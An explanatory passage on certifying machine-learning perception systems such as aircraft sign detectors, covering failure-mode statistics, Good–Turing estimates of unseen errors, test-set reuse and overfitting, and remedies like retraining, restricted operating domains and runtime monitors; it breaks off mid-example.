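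The analysis can also run in the other direction, from an error found in testing back to its cause. This is how the team would fill in the table for the sign detector:

| | Distant signs in fog | Signs behind grass |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Missed sign | Missed sign |
| Insufficiency | Poor generalisation | Poor generalisation |
| Proposed cause | Few such images in training | Training images all from winter |
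| Effect on the system | Detection about two metres later | No detection at any distance |
| Possible hazard | Slightly late warning to the crew | Aircraft passes the sign without a warning |
| Possible measure | More foggy images | More summer images, or cut the grass |

The grass is more dangerous than the fog even though the fog caused more misses, so ranking failure modes by number of errors would put these two in the wrong order. As the aircraft rolls forward in fog, it soon gets within 14 metres of the sign, and the network missed none of 80 signs at that range. A sign behind grass may stay hidden throughout the approach, so taking more images may not help.

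Sorting errors can't reveal hazards that involve no error, such as the car following the old lane markings at the roadworks. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the FMEA with a second analysis that also identifies when accurate outputs could be dangerous. It would cover, for example, a drone that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right when they meet head-on.

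### Whether a certificate needs explanations

Researchers disagree about how much of this an authority should ask for. Durand and colleagues think that understanding a network's inner layers may help with debugging but is "unnecessary for the certification argument". They think an authority should judge the whole system's performance, as it does with hardware. Network designs are too varied and change too quickly for anyone to certify each one by examining its inner layers. Requiring interpretable networks would also exclude some of the best-performing ones.

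Gariel and colleagues, from the same company, accept that current techniques can't make a network as transparent as ordinary software, but they are more hopeful about using explanations to study its failures on the certification set.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as one of the foundations of its guidance on machine learning. The guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability, which ECSS also adopts. The first is the information that developers and investigators need to understand the model itself. The second is an understandable account of how the system reached a result, given to the person using it, such as a pilot who has to decide whether to trust an alert.

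Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Durand and colleagues do want to know when their network fails. They search simulated landings, map the failures by distance and angle of descent, and propose giving developers general descriptions of the failure regions. None of this requires looking inside the network. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains also found the problem without looking inside a network, by knowing what a drain means for a patient.

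Durand and colleagues are right that an authority can measure an error rate in known conditions without knowing what causes the errors. Explanations are more useful for conditions that the certification set barely covers, provided they lead to predictions that can be tested. A heat map that only seems to make sense adds little to the safety case. If the lung network relies on drains, for example, it should also raise false alarms for patients whose lungs have healed but who still have a drain. An assessor can check this by collecting X-rays of such patients, even if the test set contained hardly any, and may find a failure mode that sorting the errors would not have revealed.

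## Is a failure mode real, and how many have been missed?

Errors may share a feature by coincidence. A team can usually check whether a suspected failure mode is real by testing the model on new images that fit its description. There may also be rare failure modes that caused none of the errors on the certification set. A team can never rule this out completely, but the number of kinds of error that turned up only once gives a rough idea of how much has been missed.

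### Six misses against the sun

In an invented example, a sign detector makes 30 errors on 3,000 images. The camera faces the sun in 60 of the images, and the detector makes 6 of its errors on these. Its error rate is 10 percent on the images facing the sun and 0.8 percent (24 of 2,940) on the others.

With so few images against the sun, the 95 percent confidence interval for their error rate is wide, from about 4 to 21 percent, but even its lower end is well above 0.8 percent. If the sun made no difference, six or more of the 30 errors would fall among those 60 images by chance only about one time in 50,000.

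This calculation treats the images as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 300 flights, ten from each, and that the camera faced the sun throughout six of the flights. Suppose also that each of those six flights has one error, and the other 24 errors are spread over 20 of the other flights. There is still good reason to suspect the sun, because the probability that all six flights would have errors by chance is about one in four million.

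If all six errors come from one flight, little evidence remains for the failure mode. The other five flights into the sun had no errors. Of the 300 flights, 21 had at least one error, and six flights picked at random would include at least one of those 21 about 35 percent of the time. Something went wrong on that one flight, but the cause could be a smear on the windscreen or a faded sign at that airport. The interval for one flight in six runs from 0.4 to 64 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

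A small slice without errors is weak evidence too. If the detector had read all 60 signs against the sun correctly, its error rate there could still be as high as 4.9 percent. A slice of ten images with a true error rate of 10 percent shows no errors 35 percent of the time. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) describes a wearable device that recognises what its user is doing and was tested on only five recordings of each activity. By the paper's method for calculating intervals, even five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy of 57 percent.

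### Searching many slices

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm for about one harmless slice in twenty, so a team that tests 100 of them will report about five failure modes that don't exist. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of slices. With 100 slices, a result counts as a failure mode only if chance would produce it less than once in 2,000 tests.

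The six misses against the sun easily pass this test if they come from separate flights. They would pass even if the team had searched all 1,296 combinations of conditions in the requirements for the taxiway sign classifier. But the correction hides real failure modes. Four misses among the 60 images would fail the test for 100 slices, even though that is an error rate of nearly 7 percent.

Sometimes nobody can count the comparisons, because an inspector or a slice discovery algorithm picked the group for being full of errors. The team then needs new data. Before collecting it, the team writes down a description of the group and decides which result would confirm the failure mode. It then collects new images that fit the description. For example, it might take 100 images against the sun, each on a separate flight, and treat four or more misses as confirmation. If the true error rate is 10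 percent, the team would confirm the failure mode 99 percent of the time. If the rate is 0.8 percent, it would do so about 1 percent of the time. The new rate will probably be below 10 percent even if the failure mode is real, since the team noticed the group when it looked especially bad.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a similar procedure for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The researchers use hypothesis tests to find suspect scenes, and experts propose conditions that could be responsible. The researchers then add those conditions to a statistical model of the sensor and test again. The second test can confirm the conditions only if it uses scenes that the experts did not use to propose them.

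### Estimating what has not appeared

The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. Suppose the team has sorted its 30 errors into kinds, and four errors are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future errors that will be of unseen kinds is

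$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{4}{30} \approx 13\%$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of errors. Since the detector errs on 1 percent of images, errors of unseen kinds should occur in about 0.13 percent of images.

This works because each error can be compared with the other 29, which are almost as large a sample as the full list. The other 29 include an error of the same kind for all but four of the 30 errors, so an error was new to a sample of that size four times in 30.

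The estimate gives the total share of unseen kinds but not their number. The 13 percent could be one failure mode that the team was unlucky to miss, or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that no method can guarantee an average squared error below 0.25/*n*. With 30 errors, that is a typical error of about 9 percentage points in the worst case, so the true share could easily be 5 or 20 percent.

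The method assumes that the errors are independent and occur in the same proportions as they would in use. It also requires a fixed definition of a kind, because the estimate depends heavily on it. If the team files all 30 errors under "missed sign", no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. If it distinguishes errors by airport, hour, weather and distance, almost every error is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100 percent. Before looking at the errors, the team should therefore decide how finely to divide them, preferably so that each kind would need its own repair.

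Pal and colleagues show the same effect in data on human movement. They call a state a blind spot if the data contain fewer than a chosen number of examples of it. They divided 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor to get 44 states, then by the intensity of movement to get 78. The share of the data in blind spots grew each time, although the data stayed the same. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, 95 percent had a main diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times.

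These figures describe gaps in the data, not failure modes, and a model may perform well on a rare state. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the reported results from observed frequencies. The results therefore assign zero probability to any state that never appeared, an error that Good–Turing estimation corrects.

### Lessons from fuzzing

Software testers have more experience with this estimate. In fuzzing, a tool feeds many generated inputs to a program and checks for crashes or other signs of a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to collecting insects in a rainforest, where ecologists want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, a species can be a path the program takes through its code.

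The tool can count paths even when it finds no bugs. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as something new, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that a certification company could set limits on this residual risk and state the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

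The estimates go wrong when the search learns from its own results, as many modern fuzzers do. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates are far too low for such searches, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search goes on. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer. A team testing a sign detector can make a related mistake by collecting extra images taken against the sun and adding the resulting errors to its list. This increases *n* but not *f*<sub>1</sub>, so the estimate falls although the team has learned nothing about other failure modes.

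Estimates can also be too high. One run of a program may reach hundreds of new pieces of code, and counting each separately makes new discoveries look far more likely than they are. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the runs that reach at least one piece of code seen only once. On eight programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

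For the sign detector, a flight is the natural equivalent of a run. If all six misses against the sun come from one flight, this kind of error looks well documented when the team counts images, but it has been seen on only one flight. Suppose the four unique errors come from four other flights, and every other kind of error appeared on at least two. Then five of the 300 flights contain a kind of error seen on no other flight, so the next flight has about a 1.7 percent chance of revealing a new kind.

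Neural networks have no ready-made equivalent of code paths, so a team has to define the kinds itself. The National Academies list as an open research question whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set, but road vehicle manufacturers already need an answer. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 calls for assessing whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small", and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. A high Good–Turing estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a low estimate can mislead if the team has defined the kinds poorly.

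### A better model leaves fewer errors to study

If the developers improve the detector until it makes only three errors on 3,000 images, all three may well be of different kinds. The Good–Turing estimate would then be that 100 percent of future errors will be of unseen kinds. If the detector makes no errors, the estimate can't be calculated. The error rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the team has no failure modes to examine. The most dangerous failure mode could be one that affects only one image in 10,000, and such a mode has a 74 percent chance of causing no errors in a test of this size.

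Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly the evidence from a clean result fades. The paper concerns tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models, but the calculation applies to any independent trials. If a model fails with probability *p*<sub>u</sub> when it is unsafe and *p*<sub>s</sub> when it is acceptable, then *n* trials without a failure multiply the odds that it is unsafe by

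$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Suppose the true failure rate is either 1 or 0.5 percent. If 520 trials produce no failures, the odds that the higher rate is the true one become about 14 times lower. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result makes those odds only 1.3 times lower. At these lower rates, a single observed failure is stronger evidence than 520 trials without one.

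A test can get around this by being much more likely to expose an unsafe model than a safe one. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a testing campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One campaign without a success then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary trials without a failure at the rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. A campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of both provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, so a harder test isn't necessarily better.

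### Tests built to find failures

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that when failures are rare, ordinary testing can spend most of its budget on runs where nothing goes wrong. Testers therefore look for failures on purpose. They can add images from difficult conditions to the test set, distort ordinary images to see when the model fails, or search for failures in a simulator, as Bayesian safety validation does.

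Sahu and Carlan's defect-based testing shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Their stop-sign recogniser missed 3.3 percent of signs in the original test images and 32.6 percent after they added artificial snow. In the test set for their railway network, 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels appeared together in at least one image, but fog wasn't among the labels. When they added artificial fog, the score for how well the network outlined the tracks and other objects fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent.

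Results from enriched tests can't go straight into an error rate. Suppose the sign team collects another 540 images against the sun, and the detector again misses 10 percent:

| Images | Number | Missed | Error rate | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the sun | 600 | 60 | 10% | 2% |
| All others | 2,940 | 24 | 0.8% | 98% |
| Simple total | 3,540 | 84 | 2.4% | |
| Weighted by share in use | | | 1.0% | |

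The detector hasn't changed, but the simple total more than doubles its apparent error rate. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use, as in importance sampling, brings the estimate back to 1.0 percent.

The extra images are still useful. If they come from many flights, they narrow the interval for the error rate against the sun from 4–21 percent to about 8–13 percent.

The weights have to come from a source other than the enriched set, such as flight records. The images within each condition also have to be typical of that condition. Tests on artificial snow of one fixed density don't measure how often the recogniser fails in real snowfall, which varies in density.

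Some test images have no usable weight. Sahu and Carlan also altered images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the test data had never produced, and the recogniser missed 98.3 percent of the resulting stop signs. Nobody knows how often, if ever, a camera would see anything like these images. They may help testers find a failure mode, but estimating how often it occurs requires other data.

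*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) makes the same point about automated cars. Developers test these cars in difficult scenarios, often in simulators, and measure how many kinds of scenario they have covered. But even if they cover every kind, they can't know the probability of a crash without also knowing how often each scenario occurs. Searching for difficult scenarios also isn't always the best way to improve safety, because it may find faults that almost never matter, while ordinary driving tends to reveal frequent faults first.

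### The long tail

Even a diligent team may be unable to find most failure modes if there are very many. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical automated cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all.

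The second car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1 percent of them. If the developers fix all the kinds they found, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both cars start with the same failure rate, but finding and fixing failures greatly reduces it only for the first car.

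The number of possible combinations of subsystems is one reason to expect a long tail. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a problem, and counts 100<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. That figure counts each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, still far too many to test, although most may be harmless.

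Training alone doesn't remove rare failures. *Driving the Long Tail*, by the automated driving company Mobileye, explains that a failure in a tiny fraction of the training data adds only a similarly tiny amount to the error that training reduces. Training therefore does little to correct the failure, even if the model fails every time the situation occurs.

A long list of rare faults may add very little risk for one user but much more across a large fleet. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one such bug hardly improves reliability for a single user. But in a fleet of 5,000 machines that run all the time, each bug would cause about one failure a year, and thousands of such bugs could account for most of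 the risk.

Developers can also point out that complex software has always been improved by fixing bugs as they appear. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the big technology companies as an example. The reply is that their software is still full of bugs and is useful anyway because it doesn't need to be highly reliable. That is a fair reply for an aircraft or a car, which does need to be, but it doesn't show that any particular system has a long tail.

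The record of surprises can help to show how many kinds have been missed. The share of recorded surprises that are the only one of their kind is an estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind (the Good–Turing estimate). After a billion miles, Koopman's first car has met almost every kind of surprise several times, so this share is close to zero. The second car has met about 1,000 surprises, and the share is about 99 percent. An authority could therefore ask for this share before it accepts a plan to find and fix the remaining failures. A reliable estimate would need many recorded failures, and near misses are easier to collect in such numbers than crashes.

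Koopman's example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, but failures that look different can have a common cause. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A list of surprises might count a child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a safety vest separately, although better training data could fix both. Grouping failures by cause therefore shortens the tail, but Koopman still doubts that developers will catch enough of the rare cases in the foreseeable future.

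## Can the certification set be used again after its errors have been studied?

An assessor who finds that a sign detector misses signs behind tall grass will want to tell the developers so that they can fix the problem. But once they change the model in response, the certification set has influenced its development. The new model may do better on these images because it has learned to see signs behind grass, or merely because it now handles these particular images, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set whose contents have leaked to the modeller "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". An assessor can still reuse the set, but its results become less reliable the more the developers learn from each test.

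### A hundred equal models

Suppose developers have 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and an assessor scores all of them on the same 1,000 items. The standard deviation of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model will appear to be about 92.4 percent accurate, although it is no better than the others. With 76 errors in 1,000, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate is 9.1 percent, which is below the true rate of 10 percent.

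Correcting this bias takes relatively few extra items if all the models existed before the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, an assessor needs about 740 items to be 95 percent confident that one model's measured accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the truth. Having the same confidence for all 100 models at once takes 1,660 items, and for 10,000 models, 2,580.

### When each score guides the next attempt

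The correction fails when developers design each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. A competitor submits sets of random yes-or-no answers to the test items, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each of these sets matches slightly more than half of the correct labels by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages.

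With 1,000 items and 100 random submissions, the best single submission scores about 54 percent and the vote about 57. With 1,000 submissions, the figures are 55 and 71 percent. On new items, the vote would be right only half the time. In general, the exaggeration from such an attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas for models fixed in advance it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

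A conscientious analyst can do the same thing by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to its label. The analyst kept only the features whose correlation with the label was strong enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the test set and 50 percent on new data. The test score was too high because the analyst had used the test set to help choose the features, even though checking them against it seemed like good practice.

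Developers follow a slower version of this procedure when they try a repair, check whether the certification score rises, and keep the repair if it does.

### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout ("holdout" is another word for a test set). An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the developers and the data:

1. It compares the model's score on the training set with its score on the test set.
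2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points with some random noise added, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Developers whose models don't overfit learn almost nothing about the test set, so they can't tune a model to it. In the simulation with random numbers, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63 percent, though its settings were looser than the proof requires.

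Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if that score beats the developers' previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the practical version, the margin is about one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. Blum and Hardt tried this on 1,785 submissions to a machine learning competition on Kaggle, and the top ten barely changed.

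The Ladder has weaknesses that matter for certification. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same would presumably apply if several manufacturers shared one certification set and exchanged information.

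Both methods also need a great deal of data before their guarantees apply. The alternative is to collect a new test set for every round, for which *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula. To measure accuracy to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence over 100 rounds, the formulas require:

| Procedure | Test items needed |
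|---|---|
| All 100 models fixed before the test | 1,660 |
| New data for every round | 166,000 in total |
| Ladder (best score so far only) | about 280,000 |
| Reusable holdout, budget of ten | about 55 million |

The last two figures come from worst-case proofs, and much smaller sets are often enough. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. When there are many rounds, the Ladder needs fewer items than using new data each time. For 1,000 rounds, it needs about 350,000 items, compared with 2.1 million for new data.

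But a certification project is more likely to have five rounds than 1,000, and five new test sets would require only 5,300 items in total. A precision of 5 points is also too coarse for most safety limits. For Pai's sign detector, the miss rate required in testing is only 2.4 points below the highest rate that the safety objective allows.

### Limited attempts and sealed data

A simpler rule is to tell developers only whether the model passed, and to limit the number of attempts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that likewise gives only yes-or-no answers. Developers who hear only "fail" learn nothing else from the test that could guide their next model. The sequence of models is therefore effectively fixed before the first test, and the assessor can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of a wrong pass among the attempts. With five attempts at 1 percent each, the aircraft braking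 component needs about 23,000 sign encounters without a failure to pass, instead of 15,000 with a single attempt.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops more efficient rules of this kind for medical algorithms that developers modify repeatedly. They suit the small test sets common in medicine, where good labelled data are hard to get.

A result of "fail" doesn't help anyone repair the model, however. An assessor who wants developers to learn from the errors can split the set into one part for analysis and another for confirmation. The developers may study the first part freely, and even train on it, while the assessor withholds the second until they have finished. All images from the same flight have to go in the same part.

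If the confirmation part needs 15,000 encounters, an equal split requires 30,000 in total. Only about half of the rare failures will be in the part available for study. If the model fails on the confirmation part and the developers examine those failures, the assessor needs another sealed set.

A simulator can generate new images for every round at little expense. A fleet that makes 400 flights a week, with two signs per flight, would need about 19 weeks to collect another 15,000 real encounters.

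A new test set can be harder or easier than the old one, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the developers overfitted to the old set. The assessor should run the unrepaired model on the new set as well. If both models score lower on the new set than the unrepaired model did on the old set, the new images are probably harder. If the repaired model beat the unrepaired model on the old set but not on the new set, the repair probably worked only for the old images.

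### What happened to reused benchmarks

In practice, reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. The best-known evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set that followed the original as closely as possible, and a broad range of models scored 4 to 10 points lower on it (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

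Newer models had smaller drops than older ones. If tuning to the old test sets (adaptive overfitting) had caused the drops, newer models should have had the largest, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. The models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was probably not the cause, and that the models were sensitive to tiny differences between the old and new images.

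Kaggle competitions provide a broader test. Kaggle splits the test data in two, shows competitors their scores on one part during the contest, and uses the other part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that the two scores generally move together, although some competitions had large gaps.

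One exception was a contest on Higgs boson data. The team that led the public ranking adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and came eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

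Researchers have several explanations for why the damage is usually small:

- The theory allows for developers who exploit every score, whereas most real developers change course only after a clear improvement. Blum and Hardt point out that they are then, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.
- Models tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 similar models offer far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this explanation.
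- Many benchmarks have a large number of possible answers, which makes overfitting through repeated scores harder, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). That is less reassuring for a detector that only has to decide whether a sign is present.

These findings give only limited support for reusing a certification set. The benchmark studies show that better models stayed better, but an authority needs to know the error rate itself, and an 11-point drop in accuracy would undermine most safety claims, whatever caused it. Kaggle competitors also see only their scores on the hidden labels, whereas a developer who studies a certification set's errors sees which items the model got wrong.

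The risk is greatest for individual failure modes, because each involves few images. In the earlier example, the detector missed 4 of the 40 distant signs in fog. If the developers train on those four images, the network will probably learn to detect the signs in them, and its miss rate on the 40 signs will fall to zero. The upper confidence bound would then be 7.2 percent, even if the network still misses 10 percent of such signs elsewhere. The overall accuracy on the 599 signs would rise by less than one percentage point, so the change would be hard to see in a study of average scores.

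*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) considers medical algorithms that developers retrain on data gathered after release. Ideally, developers would test each new version on new, independent data, but those who update an algorithm often may be tempted to keep using the same patients. The paper examines overfitting to a fixed test set and proposes a possible solution.

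### Who may see the errors

In the scheme of Durand and colleagues, an internal certification team, or one working with engineers who represent the authority, controls every data collection campaign. It keeps some of the data for the certification set and releases the rest to the developers. When the developers submit a model, the team runs it on the certification data and returns the results. The developers may not retrain on the failing examples, but the team may tell them the general characteristics of the conditions in which the model fails, such as long distances from the runway.

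The developers then improve the model and the process repeats "until a satisfactory performance is met". Durand and colleagues set no limit on the number of rounds. If a model exactly at the permitted error rate had an independent 5 percent chance of passing each time, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Attempts with similar models on the same images are not independent, so the true chance is lower by an unknown amount.

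The US medical regulator is stricter. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding guidance for software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. In it, the agency discourages repeated use of test data, especially after developers have retrained the algorithm. A company that still wants to reuse data should show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably, and should take these precautions:

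- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
- retire images from outdated equipment
- set a small, fixed limit on how often any case can serve in a test
- keep the images away from everyone outside the assessment team, and release only summary results
- log who used the data, under what conditions and with what results

If the database holds 5,000 cases and each test draws 500, two tests will share only about 50 cases on average. The FDA also wants separate results for reused and new cases, because a better score on the reused ones may mean the developers have tuned the algorithm to them. With about 50 reused cases, only a large difference between the two scores would be convincing evidence of tuning.

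The FDA also requires companies to control their staff's access to results for subgroups of patients, a requirement that Durand and colleagues' scheme doesn't have. Telling developers that the algorithm does badly on one kind of patient could therefore break the FDA's rules.

The risk from such a hint is limited by how much information it carries. Dwork and colleagues proved that if everything the developers learn from a test set fits into *k* bits, the chance of a wrong result rises by a factor of at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose the braking component fails its first test, and the assessor gives the developers one of 16 descriptions from a list written beforehand, such as "fog" or "sign partly covered". Only 17 models could then be tested on this set, the first one and one successor for each description. Dividing the 5 percent among them raises the required number of encounters from 15,000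 to about 29,100. With a list of 1,000 descriptions, it would be about 49,500.

A single failing photograph of 100 kilobytes contains 800,000 bits, so the same formula would require almost three billion encounters. Showing one photograph surely does much less damage than this figure implies, but the theorem can't rule out that much.

This supports Durand and colleagues' distinction between descriptions and images, provided the assessor limits the number of rounds and chooses from a fixed list. The FDA's stricter rule makes more sense when assessors and developers talk freely, because nobody can then measure how much the developers have learned.

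## What should be done about a failure mode that remains?

Once a team has found a failure mode in a finished model, it can retrain the model, use it in fewer conditions, add more observations, add a runtime monitor, hand over to a person, warn the user or accept the risk. Nearly every choice needs new evidence, because the existing test results describe the system without the remedy. For the invented sign detector that misses signs behind tall grass, the choices look like this:

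| Choice | For signs behind grass | Main cost | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Add summer images | The old test results describe a different model | A full new test, with many covered signs |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Use the detector only at airports that keep the grass short | Fewer airports | Inspection records from those airports |
| Add observations | Fit a second camera or network | Equipment and more false alerts | How often both miss the same sign |
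| Add a runtime monitor | Compare detections with a map of the airport's signs | Alarms when the map is out of date | The share of missed signs it catches |
| Hand over to a person | Ask the pilot to look for the sign | Attention and time | Trials with pilots who don't expect a fault |
| Warn the user | Describe the weakness in the manual | Very little | Signs that users notice the condition and act |
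| Accept the risk | Change nothing | The harm that remains | A bound on the risk that is below the limit |

### Retraining

A network uses the same weights for every input, so training on summer images can also change its output for a sign in snow. The assessor therefore has to repeat the whole test, not just the part with grass. It helps to run the old and new models on the same images and list those that only the new one gets wrong. If retraining fixes the errors on three covered signs but causes errors on four other signs, the error rate rises even though the failure mode has shrunk.

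Burton treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem because one model may have to meet several safety goals with conflicting limits, and a change that reduces misses may add false alarms. Burton expects that for many applications, a convincing safety argument will be possible only if the function covers fewer situations or is allowed to be unavailable more often.

### Using the model in fewer conditions

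Durand and colleagues suggest this remedy for their runway detector, whose estimated failure probability of 5.8×10⁻³ was above its limit of 10⁻⁴. To meet the limit, they would switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it works better.

Restricting the detector to images taken within 2 nautical miles is enough only if nearly all the failures happen further out. Under the assumed distances, about 18 percent of the images in use come from beyond 2 nautical miles. The restricted detector meets the limit only if those images account for at least 98.6 percent of the original failure probability, because the remaining 1.4 percent would use up the whole allowance.

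The aircraft also loses the camera's help in the outer half of the original domain, which extended to 4 nautical miles. Satellite navigation and radio guidance have to cover that half. At 100 knots, the detector would be on for the last 72 seconds.

The aircraft also needs a way to determine when it is within 2 nautical miles of the runway. If it uses satellite navigation for this, losing the satellite signal also disables the detector, just when the crew most needs another source of position. It could use height instead, since an aircraft on a 3-degree descent is about 640 feet above the runway at that distance.

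The team picked the boundary after seeing where the detector failed, so the evidence for the restricted system should come from new approaches inside that boundary.

Restrictions work well for conditions that an instrument or an operator can recognise without the model. Distance is easy to recognise this way, and fog is fairly easy because airports measure visibility. Grass in front of a sign is harder, because the system would have to detect the grass from the same camera images in which it misses the sign. The practical restriction is therefore to require the airport to mow on a suitable schedule.

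### More observations

The rule in the braking example confirms a sign after six detections in twelve images. It helps little when the sign is behind grass, because the grass is still there in the next image.

A second network might help, but only on inputs that it gets right and the first gets wrong. Suppose each of two networks misses 1 percent of signs. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same sign once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose grass hides 0.3 percent of signs from both networks, and their other misses are independent. Each still misses 1 percent overall, but both miss the same sign about once in 330 encounters, 30 times as often. Two networks trained on the same winter images could easily share misses in this way.

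The team also has to decide what to do when the networks disagree. Alerting when either network detects a sign reduces misses but adds false alerts, and requiring both to detect it does the opposite.

A backup that works on a different principle is less likely to share the weakness. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, advise engineers to take account of redundant components that don't use machine learning, since these may justify less demanding requirements for the learned component. For example, a backup could combine a map of the airport's signs with the aircraft's position. Grass wouldn't affect this backup, but an outdated map or a wrong position would.

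### A monitor can be wrong too

A runtime monitor is designed to detect outputs that are likely to be wrong and block them. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, describes a monitored classifier as a component that can give a correct output, a wrong output or no output. Ideally, the monitor would block all the wrong outputs and none of the correct ones.

Real monitors miss some errors and block some correct outputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images, and its monitor blocks 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 3 percent of the right ones:

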